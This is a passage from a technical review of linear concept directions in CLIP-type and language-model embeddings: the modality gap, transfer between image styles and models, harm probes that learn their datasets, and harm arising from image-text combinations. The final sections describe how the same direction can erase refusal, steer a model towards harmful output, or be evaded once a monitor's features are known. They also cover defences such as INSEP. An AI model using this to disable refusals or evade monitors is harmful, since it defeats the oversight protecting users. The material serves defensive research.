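Liang and colleagues give two causes. The first is present before training. In a network with random weights, each nonlinear layer tends to reduce the angles between vectors, so the outputs end up in a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights give a different cone, so a joint model, which has two encoders, starts with two cones.

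The second cause is that the contrastive loss keeps the cones apart. When the team moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together, the loss rose from its minimum at the original distance of 0.82. This effect disappeared at higher temperatures. In a small simulation, the effect depended on mismatches, where an image is closer to another image's caption than to its own.

To compare the two causes, the team trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO. With an ordinary random start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For another model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. The gap still grew to 0.75 during training, 57% of the ordinary model's final gap.

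Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) argue in *It's Not a Modality Gap* that contrastive training alone is enough to create the gap. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, aligned the two cones of embeddings, and trained the model on 2,048 images, each paired with itself. This setup had only one modality, no mismatched pairs and no initial gap. By the end of training, the loss was zero and the centroids were only 0.06 apart, but a linear classifier identified which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy, up from chance before training.

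This shows that embeddings from two encoders can separate even when both encode the same modality. But 0.06 is much smaller than 0.82, and Liang and colleagues reached a gap of 0.75 from almost none when they used real captions. Most of the distance in CLIP therefore probably depends on how images and captions differ. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists mismatched pairs, insufficient training and biased information in the data among the proposed causes. Researchers still disagree about the role of initialisation. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves, under assumptions described as realistic, that initialisation and training produce the gap together, while *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) presents training as the root cause whatever the initialisation.

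Training can reduce the gap. Fahim and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of CLIP with extra loss terms that spread embeddings out and pull matching pairs together. The distance between centroids was then 0.08 and the linear classifier's accuracy was 73%, compared with 0.66 and 100% after ordinary fine-tuning. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained with a similar spreading term, so its gap may be smaller than CLIP's.

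#### Two ellipsoids

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examine CLIP's vectors before the model rescales them to length one. Images lie in a thin shell shaped like a tilted ellipsoid, and captions lie in another. Both shells are centred away from the origin, and no embeddings lie near the middle of either. Although the contrastive loss gives no coordinate a special role, a few coordinates account for most of the offset, and two of the 512 are enough to separate all the COCO images from the captions.

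Levi and Gilboa suggest that an off-centre shell helps the model deal with ambiguity. A common scene often fits several captions in a batch, but the loss treats all except one as wrong. If the scene's embedding is close to the average direction, it is moderately similar to all of them, which reduces the penalty. Rare content can be farther from the average. Images and captions also have different distributions of how typical each item is of its group, and Levi and Gilboa propose that the gap between the two sets of embeddings helps the model match these distributions.

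They did not study harmful content. But if graphic violence is rare in the training data, part of the difference between violent and ordinary images may reflect how rare violent images are, and a detector that uses this direction might also flag harmless but unusual pictures.

### Why a fixed offset cancels in a difference but not in a score

For a concept direction, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is the same for every pair. Suppose that each image embedding $x$ equals its caption's embedding $y$ plus a fixed vector $g$. Adding a fight to the scene then causes the same shift in both modalities:

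$$x' - x = (y' + g) - (y + g) = y' - y$$

The concept direction $d$ is therefore the same for images and text. But the score of a single input still contains the offset:

$$d \cdot x = d \cdot y + d \cdot g$$

In the earlier example of the street and the kitchen, the safe captions scored −0.31 and the harmful ones 0.32, so a threshold at zero separated them. If $d \cdot g$ is 0.4, the matching images score 0.09 and 0.72. They are as far apart as before, but a threshold at zero now flags both. To correct for this, one can either raise the threshold to about 0.4 or subtract each modality's average embedding before scoring.

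The offset can also change which label CLIP gives to an image. Liang and colleagues had CLIP label photographs of faces, with crime-related and animal labels among the options. When they widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97, the share of photographs of white people given one of these offensive labels fell from 15.7% to 13.7%, and the share for each of the other six groups also fell. Moving all images along $\Delta$ changes each label's score by a different amount, because the labels have different dot products with $\Delta$.

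In CLIP, the gap is close to a fixed offset when averaged over a class of objects. Zhang and colleagues found that the class-level gaps on COCO had nearly the same length (0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04) and an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall gap. Gaps for individual pairs matched the overall gap less closely, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.70. The gap was also almost at right angles to the variation among images and among captions. A direction within this variation therefore has a $d \cdot g$ close to zero, so even its threshold should carry over between images and text.

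To test the consequences, they trained a linear classifier for 80 kinds of object on CLIP's image embeddings and applied it to captions. The table gives macro F1, which combines missed and false detections and gives every object equal weight.

| Input to the classifier | Original embeddings | Each modality's average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| Captions | 54.3% | 61.7% |

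Subtracting the averages recovered about half of the loss. Some of the rest may be unrelated to geometry, since captions often leave out objects in the picture. Zhang and colleagues also report that predictions for an image and its caption agreed 96% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach because most of the 80 objects are absent from any given picture, and even a random classifier scored 86%.

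Other measurements confirm that a fixed offset is only part of the difference. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) reports a case in which the gap between the centroids fell by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020, while the average cosine distance between centred partners stayed at 0.685, a cosine similarity of about 0.32. Subtracting the averages is still useful. *TextME* (2026) uses it to apply networks trained only on text embeddings to other modalities, and some steering methods do the same with activations.

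Completely closing the gap between image and text embeddings isn't always best. Restrepo and colleagues moved image and text embeddings closer together by varying amounts, joined each pair into one vector, and trained linear probes on these vectors. Partly closing the gap improved the probes on both medical and everyday data, but closing it fully sometimes made them slightly worse. A probe with its own offset term can absorb a fixed shift, so the changes in performance presumably came from rescaling the shifted vectors to length one, or from easier training. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) also warns that a smaller average gap need not improve a model's predictions.

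### Between kinds of image

The same problem can arise without any text. A dirty carpet and a dirty swimming pool have little in common visually, and an encoder might represent dirt differently in each. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 46 vision encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP models, DINO models trained on images alone, models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and ordinary image classifiers.

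Each of the ten concepts is defined as a change between two values. Seven are changes of state, such as clean to dirty, and the other three are two to three, young to old, and dog to horse. Each concept is shown in several kinds of image. The change from two to three, for example, appears in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots.

To test transfer, Sonthalia and colleagues adapt their direction-consistency measure. They take the average difference $\hat{v}^{S}$ from one kind of image, $S$, and compare it with each difference $\Delta_t^{S'}$ from another kind, $S'$:

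$$\mathrm{DC}(S,S') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\left(\Delta_t^{S'}, \hat{v}^{S}\right)$$

They count a direction as detected if its score is significantly higher than the score for randomly chosen pairs of images, after correcting for the number of comparisons. They detected a direction in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within a single kind of image, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests between kinds. They call this pattern "fragmented linearity", meaning that a model has a direction for the concept in each kind of image but no direction shared across kinds.

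| Change | Detected within a kind | Detected between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

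Transfer was best for concepts that have the same visual cues in every kind of image. A horse has roughly the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and both faces and hands wrinkle with age. The number three has no such shared cues.

Directions transferred between kinds of image better in CLIP-like models than in ordinary classifiers. For the change from clean to dirty, 11 of the 12 transfers failed in a classifier, compared with one of 12 in a CLIP model. For the change from two to three, eight failed in the classifier and none in the CLIP model. Across all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have better transfer between kinds.

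However, a detectable direction can still be weak. When CLIP's direction for dirt was tested on a different kind of image, its significant scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, compared with 0.35 to 0.62 within a kind. The direction from kitchens scored 0.25 on other rooms, while the direction from those rooms scored 0.62. If the remaining variation is unrelated to either direction, the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.25/0.62, or 0.4. A model trained only to fill in hidden parts of images scored 0.57 on the same transfer, so a model can have a shared direction without training on text.

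Sonthalia and colleagues also used the directions as classifiers on other kinds of image, and accuracy was higher in models with better transfer. But they first subtracted the average embedding of the new kind of image, which they estimated from five images of each class. So the classifier took its direction from the original kind of image and its threshold from the new kind. A safety filter would need some labelled examples of each new kind to do the same.

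#### What follows for harmful content

None of the ten concepts is harmful, so these percentages are not estimates for nudity or violence. Nearly every direction worked within its own kind of image, but about half failed on another kind, so for harmful concepts too, good results on photographs are little evidence that a direction works on cartoons. Nudity might transfer fairly well between styles, as the change from dog to horse did, because the visible shapes stay similar. Violence covers a wider range of scenes and might transfer less well. Both guesses need testing with harmful images.

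The closest evidence on harm comes from *UnsafeBench* (2024), which tested eight safety classifiers on real and AI-generated images in 11 unsafe categories. Some classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-generated images. In a smaller test with 17 unsafe photographs and 153 altered versions, changing the artistic style or arranging images in a grid affected the accuracy of three such classifiers. Because these tests measured complete classifiers, the direction, the threshold or some other part may have failed. *UnsafeBench* also leaves open whether unsafe content remains unsafe when shown as art, so some errors may be disagreements about labels.

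### Between separately trained models

Gupta and colleagues' finding that a rotation nearly maps one contrastive model's space onto another's suggests a way to move a direction to a new model. One embeds the same images with both models, subtracts each model's average, and finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings the two sets closest:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\left\|\tilde{X} - QX\right\|_F^2$$

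The columns of $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ are the centred embeddings from the old and the new model. Finding the rotation $Q$ that best maps $X$ to $\tilde{X}$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the fit is good, a shift $\Delta$ in the old space becomes $Q\Delta$ in the new one. Rotations preserve dot products, so $Q\Delta \cdot Qd = \Delta \cdot d$, and $Qd$ can replace the direction $d$ in the new space.

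Gupta and colleagues compared CLIP with another CLIP model, SigLIP and the multimodal model FLAVA. In each pair, the two models' embeddings of the same pet photograph had a cosine similarity of nearly zero before the rotation and about 0.8 to 0.9 after it. Between CLIP and FLAVA, images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the rotation, and a rotation fitted on pets also worked on a dataset of general objects. More flexible maps brought the image embeddings closer together but worked less well on text.

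Safety filtering may weaken this result for harmful content. Gupta and colleagues' theory allows two developers to filter their data differently, but it assumes that every image and caption has some chance of being included. It also assumes that the average chance of keeping a caption does not depend on the image it accompanies. Removing all explicit images violates the first assumption, and removing only explicit captions violates the second, because such captions tend to accompany explicit images. The experiments used pets, textures and everyday objects, so researchers still need to test whether a direction for nudity transfers from an unfiltered model to a filtered one.

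A rotation has another advantage, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examines in text-only language models. If an invertible matrix $M$ maps one model's activations to another's, a steering vector $\Delta$ becomes $M\Delta$, but a probe $w$ must become $(M^{-1})^\top w$ to give the same scores. These two rules are identical for a rotation, so the same transferred vector can serve for both monitoring and editing. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), also on text-only models, found that steering vectors transferred by an orthogonal map kept much of their effect, though vectors computed in the target model worked better.

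In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) extend the idea to models of different modalities. For each word, they calculate the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then use some of the words to fit a rotation that maps one model's directions to another's, and test it on the other words. In one example, they added the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from a text-only version of Llama to the image patches in Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, which then described a photographed dog as an elephant. When they added such vectors to half of a picture, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when they used its own vectors.

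Transfer between language models and image classifiers never trained on text was much weaker, at 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. For the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, the agreement with language models disappeared once Murphy and Brostow removed what the text encoder could account for. They conclude that such agreement seems to require training towards a meaningful output, such as words or class labels. They fitted the rotation into Qwen3-VL on many kinds of common English words, but their tests on images covered only objects, so it is still unknown whether directions for violence or nudity would transfer as well.

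## Whether harm is one direction, several or none

If violence, fraud and nudity all shift a vector in the same direction, a defender can monitor or remove all three using that one direction. If each kind of harm has its own direction, the defender needs a list of harms and has to keep it up to date. If harm has no linear arrangement, the defender needs a method that doesn't rely on directions. Researchers have argued for all three possibilities, and most of the evidence comes from the activations of text-only language models.

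### One dominant direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the activations of the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each probe, they used ten harmful prompts of one kind and ten ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The probes averaged about 90% accuracy on held-out data.

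To see how many directions the probes used, the team stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and calculated its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ The square of each singular value is the part of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number $K$ of these directions that accounts for at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

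$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\geq\; \tau\left(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\right)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 probes were nearly copies of one another. If the vectors all had the same length and every pair were equally similar, a share of 95% would mean a cosine similarity of about 0.95 for each pair. A second text-only model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, also had a low effective rank, but only at lower values of $\tau$.

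Removing the dominant direction from Llama's activations raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts only from 89% to 91%, and removing all 55 directions gave the same result. Steering worked much better, probably because removal only sets the component along a direction to zero, while steering can push it past zero to the harmless side. At the strongest settings, steering nearly eliminated harmful responses, with a small loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions. It also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50% in Llama, but in Qwen the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

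There are several reasons to doubt that this direction represents harm in general. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy still averaged 87%, which means that much of the information lay outside the removed directions. On two unfamiliar datasets, the combined probes averaged only 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The small differences between the 55 vectors were also almost unrelated to the kind of harm, since clusters of similar vectors matched the dataset's categories no better than chance. The highest-scoring words for both "weapon" and "data theft" included "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

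The common baseline may explain much of the low rank. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for harm of kind $k$, $\bar\mu$ the average over all kinds, and $s$ the average for the Alpaca prompts. Then

$$\mu_k - s = (\bar\mu - s) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu)$$

The first term is the same for all 55 kinds. If the harmful questions as a group differ from Alpaca in phrasing, length or subject, this term will be large and the 55 directions will be nearly parallel, even if the term has nothing to do with harm.

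### Several related directions

Maruyama and Pace reached a different conclusion with far more data per category. They studied 39 published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training) of Olmo 3 7B, an open text-only model. For each of seven kinds of harm, they took the difference between the mean layer-15 activations for up to 1,000 harmful prompts and for an equal number of Alpaca prompts.

The seven directions never merged during training. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together. The direction for privacy violations remained the clearest outlier, with those for hate speech and discrimination in between. Training the model to follow instructions moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to a general direction computed from all seven categories, but clear differences remained.

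These findings and those of Shah and colleagues are both compatible with a large shared component plus a smaller one for each kind of harm. They differ on how small the second component is. For a defender, this matters most for outliers such as privacy violations, which a monitor built on the general direction would probably detect less well than violence.

The Olmo directions from late enough checkpoints also influenced the finished model's behaviour. Adding one could make the model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered the refusal rate only modestly from its usual 31%. This fits other evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

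### The case against a linear arrangement

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that harmful concepts in text-only models often lie on curved surfaces, tangled with harmless ones. If so, no intervention on a direction or subspace could remove the harm cleanly. They support this with a theorem, a plot and a set of defences that failed.

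According to the theorem, any non-constant function that makes activations fully independent of harm must distort them more than replacing each one with the overall average would. This is too strong as stated. Suppose a vector has two independent coordinates, one for harm and one for the scene. Setting the harm coordinate to its average removes all information about harm, keeps the scene, and distorts the vectors less than averaging both coordinates. The result would need the further assumption that harm is entangled with everything else, which is the point in dispute.

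The plot shows activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions, with a curved boundary between harmless prompts and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). However, the activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary in the full space can still separate two groups that overlap or curve around each other in two dimensions.

The failed defences are better evidence. The team trained two methods that edit a model's internal vectors to make it refuse harmful requests. The model failed to refuse 6.0% and 2.5% of plain requests, but an average of 44.3% and 44.9% across six types of jailbreak. What the methods had learned from plain requests clearly didn't cover disguised ones. This could be because the model represents harm nonlinearly, but a linear method that had learned the typical wording of plain requests would fail in the same way.

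Their remedy, COCA ("concept concentration"), rewrites the training data so that the model names any harmful concepts in a request before it answers. This lowered the jailbreak averages to 22.4% and 10.4%, and the plotted groups separated more clearly. Yang and colleagues explain this with a proof that such training concentrates information about harm in a linear subspace. But the proof is about the covariance between activations and a yes-or-no label. That covariance is always a single vector, proportional to the difference of class means, and the proof doesn't rule out further, nonlinear information about harm. The experiments do suggest that training can make harm easier to edit, so its geometry in one model may not hold in another.

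### Probes that learn the dataset

In the Olmo work, Maruyama and Pace measured each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher along it than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless direction has an AUROC of 0.5. They ran the usual test, with new prompts from the same datasets. The most important warning is that AUROCs were already very high at the earliest checkpoints near initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing.

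A network with random weights can't have a concept of harm, but it still gives different words different vectors. If "steal" and "weapon" are common in the harmful set and rare in Alpaca, the difference between the two sets' average vectors will reflect those words, and new prompts from the same two sources will contain them too.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in finished Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using only text prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets but did very badly under other conditions. The table combines the paper's controls with those from the Olmo study.

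| Control | Expected if the probe detects harm | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on harmful prompts from another dataset | It still flags them | In one case, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Compare with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases | The probe does clearly better | The simple classifier scored 84% to 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| Keep the sentence but replace the harmful content | It stops flagging the prompts | It classified only 8% to 37% correctly as harmless | Wang and colleagues |
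| Use alarming words harmlessly, as in killing a computer process | It ignores them | It flagged 40% to 80% | Wang and colleagues |
| Reword the test prompts but keep their meaning | The untrained network scores 0.5 | Some early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 | Maruyama and Pace |
| Shuffle the training labels | AUROC is 0.5 | It averaged 0.51 over 20 runs, but single runs varied widely | Maruyama and Pace |

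The third control turns "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", which removes the harm but keeps the sentence's form. When Maruyama and Pace compared harmful prompts with harmless versions made this way, the untrained network scored close to chance, as it should. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, early scores rose again because the two sets now differed in sentence structure. A fair test therefore needs harmful and harmless prompts with the same form, and an untrained copy of the network as a baseline.

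The angles between directions need the same checks as the accuracy. Some of the arrangement of Olmo's seven categories was already visible at initialization, so it may partly reflect the vocabulary of each category rather than the harm. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the finished model still scored well on reworded prompts, and only directions from later checkpoints could reliably steer it.

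### The evidence from CLIP-type embeddings

Few comparable measurements exist for joint embeddings, and the closest ones cover only text. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) studied the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, embedding 30 words or short phrases for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence.

They use a different definition of effective rank. With $p_j$ as the share of the total squared length along direction $j$,

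$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\right)$$

This equals $m$ if the embeddings vary equally along $m$ directions. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. These values need not conflict with Shah and colleagues' single direction, because they measured how much the boundaries between harmful and safe prompts differ, while Park and colleagues measured how much harmful phrases differ from one another. All 210 phrases could share one shift away from harmless language and still vary in 187 other ways. The values are also close to their maximums, 29 for 30 centred embeddings and 209 for 210, so a varied list of harmless phrases might score about as high.

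Park and colleagues also checked whether the categories vary along the same directions. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the overlap between the subspaces is $\|U^\top V\|_F^2/k$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap was 0.028 between harmful categories, 0.021 between unrelated harmless categories, and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds. By this measure, harmful categories such as hate and self-harm have little more in common than unrelated harmless topics. However, the team had first subtracted each category's average, which removes any shift that all its phrases share, so the test could not have found a general harm direction of the kind that Maruyama and Pace looked for.

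Results from a linear classifier suggest that something like a general direction exists. Trained on all seven categories together, the classifier detected 94.5% of harmful phrases outside its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of unrelated harmless phrases, but 27.0% of harmless phrases on neighbouring subjects such as boxing, surgery and war memorials. Its harmless training examples came from subjects such as food, nature and animals, so, as in the Alpaca problem, it may partly have learned to recognise conflict and injury as topics.

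Image embeddings seem to have no equivalent of the 55 probes or the Olmo study. Benchmarks such as *UnsafeBench* measure the accuracy of whole classifiers but not the geometry of the embeddings. Image training data can also add confounds. According to *ShieldCLIP*, developers often create an unsafe example by rewriting a safe caption and generating an image from it, then label the pair unsafe because of how they made it. If the safe images are real photographs, a probe can score well by distinguishing photographs from generated images.

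Hateful memes are the best-studied harmful content in this area, but most of that work is about classification. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) describes a useful control, training a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings of memes from Facebook's research dataset and testing it on memes from Pinterest, where the common phrases are different. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) plots Arabic memes using embeddings from a fine-tuned multimodal model. Hateful and harmless memes are thoroughly mixed in the plot, but a simple classifier on the same model's embeddings detected hate effectively. The plot evidently left out information that the classifier used, which is another reason to be cautious about the curved boundary in the COCA plot.

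### Harm that exists only in the combination

Harm in memes can also be hard to detect from the picture or the words alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced a dataset with "benign confounders", in which a minimal change to either the picture or the words makes a hateful meme harmless. A classifier given only one of the two will do poorly on this dataset.

The same thing happens with questions to a multimodal assistant. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (SIUO, 2024) includes an image of the ground seen from a rooftop, paired with a request for encouragement to explore new worlds. Each is harmless alone, but together they may suggest that the user is thinking of jumping. The benchmark has 167 cases written by people and 102 produced with AI help. Images and texts were checked separately, and two commercial safety filters classed about 95% of the entries as safe. GPT-4V, the best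 of 15 early models, responded safely only about 53% of the time.

As with the earlier photograph of a house, the image encoder has no access to the request, so no position in its space can mark this kind of harm. Blocking the area around the rooftop photograph would also block a tourist who wants to know which city it shows. Similarly, the text encoder has no access to the photograph, so no position in its space can mark this kind of harm either.

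Adding up separate scores for the image and the text doesn't solve this in general. Suppose one photograph, $x_1$, shows the edge of a roof and another, $x_2$, a bottle of bleach. One question, $y_1$, is "Should I take a step forward?" and the other, $y_2$, is "Can I drink a glass of this?" The pairs $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are dangerous, while the other two are merely odd. For any image score $a$, text score $b$ and threshold $t$, a correct filter would need

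$$a(x_1)+b(y_1)>t, \quad a(x_2)+b(y_2)>t, \quad a(x_1)+b(y_2)\leq t, \quad a(x_2)+b(y_1)\leq t$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four scores sum to more than $2t$, but adding the last two shows that they sum to at most $2t$. No choice of scores can satisfy all four conditions, even if $a$ and $b$ are nonlinear.

A detector therefore needs a term that depends on the image and the text jointly. CLIP's own similarity score is such a term, but it measures how well a caption fits a picture, not whether the pair is harmful. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022) trains a classifier on interactions between CLIP's image and text features, and it classified 16 of 24 confounder memes correctly. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) raised this to 20 by training a new embedding of the whole meme, in which hateful memes are far from their harmless near-copies.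 The sample is tiny, but it shows that such harm can have a location in a space for combined inputs. In principle, it can also have one in newer embedding models that process an image and its text together, and in the activations of multimodal language models.

Multimodal language models often miss harm that arises only when an image and a text are combined. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label the image alone, the text alone and the two together for 8,187 pairs of real images and texts. Models had to class each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. They were about 90% accurate when both parts were clearly unsafe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when two safe parts made an unsafe whole. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly on their own. In a simpler test with two classes, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score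 of the 17 models, 74.6%, compared with 91% for people.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the weakness also appears in more recent work. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to only 53.3% when the harm depended on the image. In a separate reading of 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous object in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, it responded to the object without recognising the danger, so here too a model could have information in its activations without using it.

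Measuring this properly also requires a text-only control. *VLSBench* (2024) found that in many multimodal safety benchmarks the text alone reveals the harm, and that simple training on text was enough for models to do well on them. A direction learned from such data could seem multimodal but depend only on the text. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides text-only counterparts for its test cases, which help show whether a model is relying on the text alone.

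*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even an image and a question together can leave the user's goal unclear, and proposes that the model ask the user instead of guessing. The rooftop request could come from someone in danger or from someone writing a travel advertisement, and both would produce the same vectors.

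## What attackers and defenders can do with the same direction

Attackers and defenders who have a concept direction can use it in the same ways, because it is only a vector. Let $h$ be an embedding or an activation, and let $d$ be a concept direction of unit length. Three simple operations cover most uses.

| Operation | Formula | Defensive use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | $h \cdot d$ | Flag harmful inputs | Check whether an input would escape the flag |
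| Add | $h + \alpha d$ | Push a model towards refusal | Push a model towards harmful content |
| Remove | $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ | Erase a harmful concept | Erase refusal |

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such methods "inherently dual-use". They point out that steering vectors can cause harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. If a monitor's features become public, adversaries can also look for inputs that don't activate them.

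Training an open model further for a new task can weaken its refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) addresses this in text-only models by computing a safety direction once from the original model and turning it into a small weight patch that users can attach to related models and detach again. Eight relatives of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, and the patch raised their scores by about 8.5 points. Reversing the patch's sign could weaken refusals across the whole family, so Han and Takahashi treat the direction files as controlled items and plan a staged release with a review for misuse.

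The argument is weaker when reading and editing need different directions. Pahde and colleagues found that a probe can detect a concept well but be a poor guide to changing it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) similarly distinguishes where refusal can be read in text-only models from where it can be controlled. Methods that read and steered a direction in the model's running total of activations barely reduced attack success, while a direction taken from the outputs of individual blocks worked much better. A published monitor may therefore be of limited use for changing a model, but anyone with the weights and some labelled examples can compute another direction.

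### Access to the weights

Customers of a hosted chatbot can only send inputs and read replies, so knowing a direction doesn't let them edit the model's activations. The provider can edit them. It can also use input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access, which Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mention in *INSEP*. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any of these. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards on such models are much easier to remove, although many users won't have the skill or the incentive. According to *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), if builders can easily steer an open-weight system, malicious actors can, for now, steer it just as easily.

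Users who have a model's weights can also undo some repairs. If a developer releases an image generator with an edited text encoder, a user can put the original encoder back. Users can sometimes recover an erased concept too, as the next section explains.

Multimodal systems are often partly open. A hosted chatbot may use a public image encoder, which outsiders can study offline. Even if the encoder is private, a rotation like those of Gupta and colleagues might map a direction from a public model into the private one. Fitting the rotation requires embeddings from both models, so a service that returns raw embeddings reveals more than one that returns only search results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that open models may help malicious actors find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

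### Who adapts to whom

When a model's weights are open, the adversary acts after the defender. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a defence for text-only models, assumes that the developer releases only the hardened model, and that the adversary then inspects it and adapts. Brugere and colleagues make similar assumptions. Their defender acts once, before release, and never sees the adversary's prompts, while the adversary has unlimited time and computing power. The provider of a hosted service, by contrast, can respond to attacks by changing the monitor or the model.

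Brugere and colleagues try to make the direction itself less useful to the adversary. Their method, INSEP, trains a text-only model until harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference of class means. If $p$ is a prompt's score along this direction, and $H$ and $S$ are the harmful and safe prompts, training reduces

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_H[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_H[p]+\mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

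The numerator is the squared gap between the groups' average scores, and the denominator measures how much scores vary within each group. Other loss terms train the model to keep refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. If this works, the direction contains little of the difference between the groups, and removing it leaves refusal mostly intact. A monitor that reads the same direction would presumably lose its signal, so the defender may have to give up using the direction for monitoring to prevent attackers from using it to disable refusal.

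The tests don't cover every way an adversary could adapt. The prompts used to estimate the direction largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and no adversary optimised a new direction against the defended model. Brugere and colleagues describe the method as making attacks harder, but not impossible.

The directions an attack relies on can also help defenders detect it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) studied harmful requests with added strings of seemingly meaningless text that make text-only models more likely to comply. These strings shifted activations towards concepts such as harmful content before the models had written anything. Steering against the shifts lowered the average score for harmful compliance from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B, while steering along random directions lowered it to 0.377. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332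 when steering along random directions. Refusals of ordinary instructions did not increase. An attacker who knew which directions the defender was monitoring might be able to make the shifts along them smaller.

### One success or broad coverage

An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to stop them all. Brugere and colleagues therefore report the average harm over five attacks, which they call breadth, and the highest harm from any one of them, which they call exposure. The table shows selected results for the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B. Harm ranges from 0 to 1, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

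| Defence | Average harm | Highest harm | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 99% |
| LAT | 0.35 | 0.86 | 87% |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 100% |

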